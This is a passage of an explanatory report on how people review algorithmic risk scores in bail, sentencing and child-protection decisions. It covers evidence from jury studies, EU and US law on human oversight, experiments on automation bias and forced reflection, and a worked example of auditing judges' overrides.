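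Mixed juries were more thorough and more lenient, but the experiment does not show that they were right more often. The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006) reported that the two kinds of jury reached similar decisions. The experiment was unlikely to find a difference because only one of the 29 juries convicted.

#### Real trials

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) provides better evidence on verdicts. It examined felony trials in Florida between 2000 and 2010, comparing pools of potential jurors because lawyers influence who ends up on the jury, whereas the pool varies from day to day largely by chance. Juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants when the pool was all white, but the gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black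 person.

The same team later studied Harris County, Texas, where people from mostly white and high-income neighborhoods are over-represented on juries. In *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2022) found that juries with more members from these neighborhoods convicted Black defendants more often and gave them longer sentences. They estimate that equal representation would halve the median sentence for Black defendants and cut their chance of a life sentence by 67%. The county has not made this change, so they projected these effects from differences between juries.

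Later mock-jury experiments partly support Sommers's results. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes work by Bergold and Kovera (2022) in which diverse juries showed more high-level reasoning than other juries. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, a post by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues on the *Journal of Politics* blog, reports that deliberating with more diverse peers changed individual jurors' minds, but that these changes may not affect the group's decision.

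#### Applying this to risk scores

None of these juries saw a risk score. They heard evidence and arguments from both sides and decided whether a person had committed a crime, which is a different task from reviewing a score. The claim that a mixed panel would review a score more carefully or fairly than a uniform one is therefore an inference.

The benefits may be smaller when a panel reviews a risk score, because everyone would start from the same number and a short list of recorded facts leaves less to discuss than a trial. According to research that Sommers reviews, diversity is most likely to harm a group's performance on tasks that are simple or that require everyone to converge on one answer. Estimating risk from nine facts arguably fits both descriptions. A panel that also questions the defendant or hears from witnesses would be more like a jury.

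The COMPAS experiment offers a little direct evidence about diverse groups. Chiang and colleagues measured how much each participant's unaided predictions varied with a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They classed a group as diverse if even its two most similar members differed sharply in these patterns. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time and the other 79 groups 75% of the time, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

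The diverse groups also seemed less fair in one respect. Each group judged two defendants who were identical except for race, and the diverse groups predicted reoffending less often for the Black defendant. But the net difference was three groups out of 13. Pairs also met the definition of diverse more easily than groups of three, so group size may explain some of the differences. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this analysis.

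A proper test would randomly vary both who is on the panel and whether it sees a score, then compare its predictions with the actual outcomes. None of the studies described here did that, and the Colorado child-protection trial did not assign team sizes at random.

### Juries built into an algorithm

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed building a jury into software that identifies toxic comments online. Such software usually learns from the majority opinion of the people who labeled the training examples, so the views of smaller groups have little influence. Gordon's team instead trained a model to predict how each of those people would label a comment. A user can then specify a jury, for example one in which half the members are women, and the software combines the predicted opinions of people who fit the description.

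In a study of whether the choice of jury affects which comments are classified as toxic, content moderators picked diverse juries, and these changed 14% of the model's classifications. The study did not test risk scores or whether a simulated jury better predicts what people will do.

Deciding whose opinion counts is a large part of judging whether a comment is toxic, because toxicity depends largely on how people see the comment. Whether a defendant is arrested again does not depend on what any juror thinks, so a more representative set of simulated jurors could still be wrong about it. Much of the case for a real jury also does not apply to a simulated one, since nobody from the community takes part and nobody can ask the defendant a question.

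The idea fits the choice of a cut-off better. That choice is a question of values, and the people who bear the consequences have a good claim to help make it. A real jury could do this too. A county could ask a representative panel of residents to set the cut-off once, after hearing from victims, former defendants and people who know the tool's error rates. The panel wouldn't need any special skill at prediction, and its decision would apply to everyone.

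### When more reviewers are worth the cost

For individual cases, the choice depends mainly on what each extra person would contribute. Members who divide the work, as the Colorado teams did, will find different facts and make different mistakes, and they can combine the facts through discussion. Twelve people who read the same page and see the same score can learn much less from one another.

A jury would also take too long for bail hearings as short as those in the mid-Atlantic city. Parole boards and child-protection agencies make fewer decisions and often use groups already. But even there, if the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding two reviewers to the first reduces the error variance by only 13%. Giving one reviewer time to call the hospital or the defendant's employer might reduce error more.

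Jurors who serve once also have not seen hundreds of earlier cases, so they may badly misjudge how common reoffending is. The court could tell them the rate, but such reminders were not enough for the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment. On the other hand, jurors have no career to protect. If judges detain people partly because they fear blame for a release that goes wrong, a jury might be more willing to act on a low score. None of these experiments tested that, since their participants had nothing to fear from a wrong answer.

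## Setting up the review and watching for failure

An agency should keep human review of a risk score if its reviewers can learn something the score leaves out and its records show that their overrides help. It should not assume that either condition holds. Most features meant to make reviewers more careful, including explanations and confidence figures, have made little difference in experiments.

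### Whether to have a review

The alternatives to human review are to follow the score automatically or to let people decide without it. Review is most likely to do better than both when reviewers hear something new about the case, as the Colorado caseworkers did, and least likely when they reread the facts that went into the score.

Before it commits to a review process, an agency can find out how often reviewers would have useful information that the score lacks. Staff could go through 100 recent files and note every fact that was relevant to the risk, missing from the score, and checkable in the time available. If 40 files contain such a fact, reviewers would often have something to add. If only two do, the agency would probably do better to send just the unusual cases to a reviewer.

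Some reasons for review have nothing to do with prediction. A judge can hear a defendant's side, or decide that jailing a mother would do her children too much harm. Those are good reasons for the judge to make the final decision, but they don't require her to estimate the risk again. The agency can keep the two jobs separate by asking her to record, whenever she overrides the score, whether she disagreed with the risk estimate or had another reason.

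### What the law requires

The law requires many agencies to have a human decision-maker. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen require human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without precisely defining it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It also required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany each score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green sees a contradiction, since a score that isn't allowed to change any decision is useless. That goes a little too far, because a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without determining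 most sentences. But the ruling gives judges little guidance on how much influence is too much, and they can't work out from a list of warnings how far to discount a score.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on each decision.

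The EU's highest court made that harder in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency (*Case C‑634/21*). The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the ruling rested on a factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

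Guidance from European data-protection authorities, which Green cites, treats very frequent agreement with the score as a sign that a decision is really automated. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to track how closely their decisions follow the score. But the rate of agreement is a poor test of the quality of review, because a reviewer could pass it by overriding scores at random.

*The Digital Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, reports that the European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It also reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change.

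The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools used in hiring, public benefits and criminal justice. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, interpret their output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override them. Two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. According to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, Article 26 also requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

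These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers most of the risk scores discussed here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

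The delay was partly due to late technical standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to reduce risks, but the article provides no measure of whether it does. An agency could give its reviewers every power on the list and still find that their overrides made decisions worse.

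### Green's objection

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm. These rules depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and he concludes from the research that people usually cannot. For instance, police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Reviewers may also have a harder job than before. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

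Rules requiring human review can reassure people even when they don't work. According to Green, they let agencies adopt tools that nobody would accept without supervision, and they shift blame onto the person who made the last decision. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although by his account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

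Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and then get public approval. He thinks officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

Some of this is too pessimistic. A reviewer can correct an algorithm without predicting better than it in general, because she only has to recognize the cases where she has information it lacks, as the emergency doctors seem to have done. Much of Green's evidence comes from people who had no such information, and he wrote before the Colorado and Northampton results.

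*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of risk management, often divided among several people. It suggests a more modest standard, calling oversight effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe, including harm that the reviewers cause. A review can therefore be worthwhile even if it misses most of the algorithm's errors.

That answers Green's claim that review cannot work, but not his point about blame, because even a successful review can protect the officials who chose a poor tool. The modest standard is also of little use unless somebody measures the harm, so an agency that keeps its review still has good reason to accept Green's demand for evidence.

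### Who reviews

Job titles are a poor guide to who will review scores well. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, a few judges did better than the score, but experience and legal background did not predict which ones. An agency could instead test candidates on old cases with known outcomes, including some files with a planted mistake, such as another person's arrest record. Finding such mistakes is close to what the job requires, and an agency can measure that skill with far fewer cases than it would need to measure skill at prediction.

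*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a score should not hurt a reviewer's career under a productivity target. The target matters even if nobody punishes overrides directly, because a reviewer who has to close ten cases an hour doesn't have time to call the hospital, although the call may be the most useful thing she could do.

A second reviewer may help, since Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the methods that improved people's use of AI advice. The second reviewer should write down an opinion before seeing the first reviewer's, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors. Someone other than these two reviewers should audit the overrides.

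### What reviewers see, and when

#### Forced reflection

*Cognitive forcing* is a psychological term for anything that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements.

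Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient. The third row is a rough calculation from the other figures.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
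| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them. It did not raise accuracy overall, apparently because participants also rejected more good advice. Based on these figures, it would raise overall accuracy only if the tool were wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

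Most risk scores are wrong more often than that, but the comparison makes forced reflection look better than it is, because participants could see in the photo the ingredient that the AI had missed. A judge who pauses for 30 seconds can't see that a low-risk defendant will be one of the few who reoffend. Forced reflection is more likely to help her notice a plain mistake, such as the miscalculated scores in Allegheny County.

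The three versions did not differ significantly. Participants found forced reflection more complex than seeing the advice at once, and they tended to trust and like the AI more when they did worse on the meals the AI got wrong. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on those meals.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, reviews similar findings and warns that too much disruption can reduce performance. An agency might therefore require pauses only when a mistake would be especially serious.

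#### Judging before seeing the score

Asking reviewers for a first judgment is one form of forced reflection. It also lets the agency measure later how far each reviewer moved from that judgment and whether the change helped. The evidence that it improves decisions is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite Green and Chen's work as showing that people decide better this way, but Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of another experiment found a small loss as well as a gain.

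Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer, which could explain why the score changed so few decisions in Douglas County.

A sensible compromise is for each reviewer to read the new information and privately write down a provisional probability before seeing the score and discussing the case. Because the figure is private and provisional, reviewers don't have to defend it in front of colleagues. If doing this for every case takes too long, doing it for a random tenth would still give an auditor some data to use.

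#### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations and displays of uncertainty are popular with regulators but have mostly been disappointing. Raees and Papangelis report that two common kinds of explanation, listing the features behind a prediction and showing similar cases, had no effect. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect either, but a "deductive" style of explanation did help. Each finding is based on only one to three studies, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used people without relevant expertise. Buçinca and colleagues also found that telling participants how confident the AI was did no better than an explanation alone.

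Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, including one where the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see inside a model were worse at catching its errors. Explanations from language models may be riskier still. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that fluent, confident text makes mistakes hard to detect.

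A plain list of the facts behind the score would probably help the reviewer more than an account of the algorithm's reasoning. If the list includes "pending charge: yes", she knows not to count the charge again. She may also spot a wrong entry more easily than a wrong score. But she may still count some facts twice, as the radiologists did even though they knew what the AI had analyzed.

The screen should also show the risk as a percentage instead of a score from 1 to 20, because caseworkers in Douglas County misread the score.

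### Advice or default

A recommendation changes decisions even when it contains no new information, as happened under Kentucky's law. Results from Allegheny County suggest that the effect is probably stronger when the recommendation is the default and departing from it takes extra effort.

A default recommendation makes sense if the tool ranks people better than most reviewers do and officials have chosen the cut-off carefully. If either is in doubt, showing only the probability is safer. Green thinks tools that inform people without recommending a decision are promising but still need testing. He also cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a score, so leaving out the recommendation does not make a score neutral.

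At the other extreme, an agency could show the score only to reviewers who ask for it. In the meal experiment, this worked about as well as the other forms of forced reflection, but participants had little else to do. The public defenders rarely opened their sentencing software, which suggests that reviewers in a busy office would rarely ask for the score.

### Limits on overrides

None of the studies described here tested a cap on overrides, but the example of Anna and Ben, the two invented reviewers from the discussion of reliance, can show its likely effect. Each disagrees with the recommendation in 100 cases. Anna overrides 40 at random, while Ben overrides 20, all cases where he has private information. Suppose the agency limits each of them to 10 overrides.

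| | Correct decisions, no cap | Correct decisions, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 52 | 58 |
| Ben | 68 | 64 |

The cap limits the damage Anna can do, but she would still do better by following every recommendation, which would give her 60. The cap also reduces Ben's overrides, which were already too few. A cap is therefore a stopgap for an agency that doesn't yet know which kind of reviewer it has.

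Requiring a written reason is more promising because it produces evidence. Reviewers should have to state a specific fact and how they learned it. A phrase such as "flight risk", which was enough in Kentucky, gives an auditor nothing to check. Staff may also avoid giving a reason by adjusting the inputs to the score, so an agency that requires reasons should also recheck a sample of the inputs.

Requiring a supervisor's approval adds a second look, but sometimes only for overrides in one direction, as with Allegheny County's default. That may be a deliberate choice to err on the side of investigating, but it means staff may disagree with the tool even when they make few lenient overrides. Green lists both written reasons and supervisor approval among the practices that still need evaluation.

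### Training and feedback

Training reviewers seems to have limited effect. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system's output. Buçinca and colleagues point to medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education beforehand did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong. This seems sensible because reviewers practice finding errors instead of just hearing that errors exist.

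Feedback has to correct a reviewer's view of the whole group without making her overreact to single cases, as some of Green and Chen's participants did. A judge also sees outcomes only for the people she released, and never learns which of those she detained would have been fine if released. Telling her about every failure as it happens would probably make her stricter but no more accurate.

A quarterly summary avoids some of this. It might show a judge that she released 60 people against the recommendation, and that 34 of them failed when the scores had predicted 33. Her reasons for those releases evidently did not predict failure any better than the scores did. If only 15 had failed, she would have learned that her overrides were good and that she could make more of them.

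### An audit that ends in a decision

In this invented example, judges in a county decide 6,000 bail cases in a year and override the recommendation in 900. The county considers releasing someone who fails three times as bad as detaining someone who would not have failed. Detention is therefore justified when the risk of failure is above 25%, and officials have set the cut-off there. Because the ratio is fixed, the auditor can add up both kinds of error without having to match release rates.

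Judges record a reason for each override. The auditor separates facts that somebody could check, such as a hospital record, from general impressions.

| Type of override | Cases | Failures if released | Failure rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release because of a checkable fact | 200 | 36 | 18% | +56 |
| Release on a general impression | 400 | 152 | 38% | −208 |
| Detain, for any reason | 300 | 45 (estimated) | 15% | −120 |

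Each needless detention avoided adds one unit of benefit, and each failure subtracts three. In the first row, judges avoided 164 needless detentions and allowed 36 failures, so the benefit is 164 − (3 × 36) = 56.

The average predicted risk was 39% in both of the first two rows. Checkable facts therefore identified people who were less than half as risky as their scores predicted, while general impressions gave the judges almost no useful information. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, since the margins of error are about 13% to 23% in the first row and 33% to 43% in the second.

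Nobody knows how many of the 300 detained people would have failed if released, but the auditor estimates 15%, based on failures among people released by more lenient judges on the same rota, who release nearly everyone with a low score. Even if the true rate were 21%, the top of the margin of error, these detentions would have done more harm than good.

Altogether, the overrides did as much harm as 272 needless detentions. That total is a reason to drop the review and follow the recommendation automatically, but the county would then lose the benefit shown in the first row. It restricts the review instead, so that judges may override the predicted risk only because of a specific fact that a clerk has confirmed. Twelve of the 300 detentions rested on such a fact, which is too few to evaluate, so the county still allows these and counts them separately. Judges may also still override for reasons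 other than risk, such as harm to a defendant's children, if they record the reason.

Before applying the new rule, the auditor checks who benefited from the good overrides. White defendants received 140 of the 200, although they were half of the people the tool recommended detaining. Perhaps their lawyers had more time to find hospital records. The restriction would preserve that gap, so the county also has pretrial staff ask every defendant why he missed a hearing, and check the answer. In the EU, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 now allows organizations that use high-risk systems, where strictly necessary and under safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect this kind of bias.

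The county repeats the audit a year later, because judges may learn to present impressions as facts. If the first row's failure rate has risen clearly above 25%, even these overrides are doing harm and the county should end them. If the law requires a person to weigh the risk, the county would then have to replace the reviewers, change what they see, or stop using the score. If all three rows had shown a benefit in the first audit, the county should have kept the review as it was.

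### Warning signs

Between audits, a supervisor can watch for patterns that call for a closer look, though none of them proves that the review is failing. Even large differences between reviewers can arise by chance. If every judge were 12% likely to override each score, judges with 100 cases each would typically show override rates from 6% to 18%.

In the mid-Atlantic court, the reaction to a publicized crime lasted only four shifts. A monthly average could hide a reaction that brief, so the supervisor should look at individual days.

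| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | Reviewers know nothing that the score leaves out | Whether they find errors planted in old files, how long they spend on each case, and whether staff are adjusting the inputs instead |
| Overrides mostly in one direction | Officials set the cut-off too high or too low | How often the people affected fail, compared with the cut-off, and whether only one direction needs approval |
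| Overrides concentrated in one group | The score misses a fact that is more common in that group | Harsh and lenient overrides separately, among people with the same score, and whether staff sought the same information about everyone |
| A jump after a publicized crime | The crime exposed a real fault in the tool | Whether people with the same scores have become riskier, and whether detentions from those days survive a second look |
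| Large differences between reviewers | Chance, or different kinds of cases | Reviewers on the same rota, the number of cases behind each rate, and how the reviewers judge an identical set of old files |
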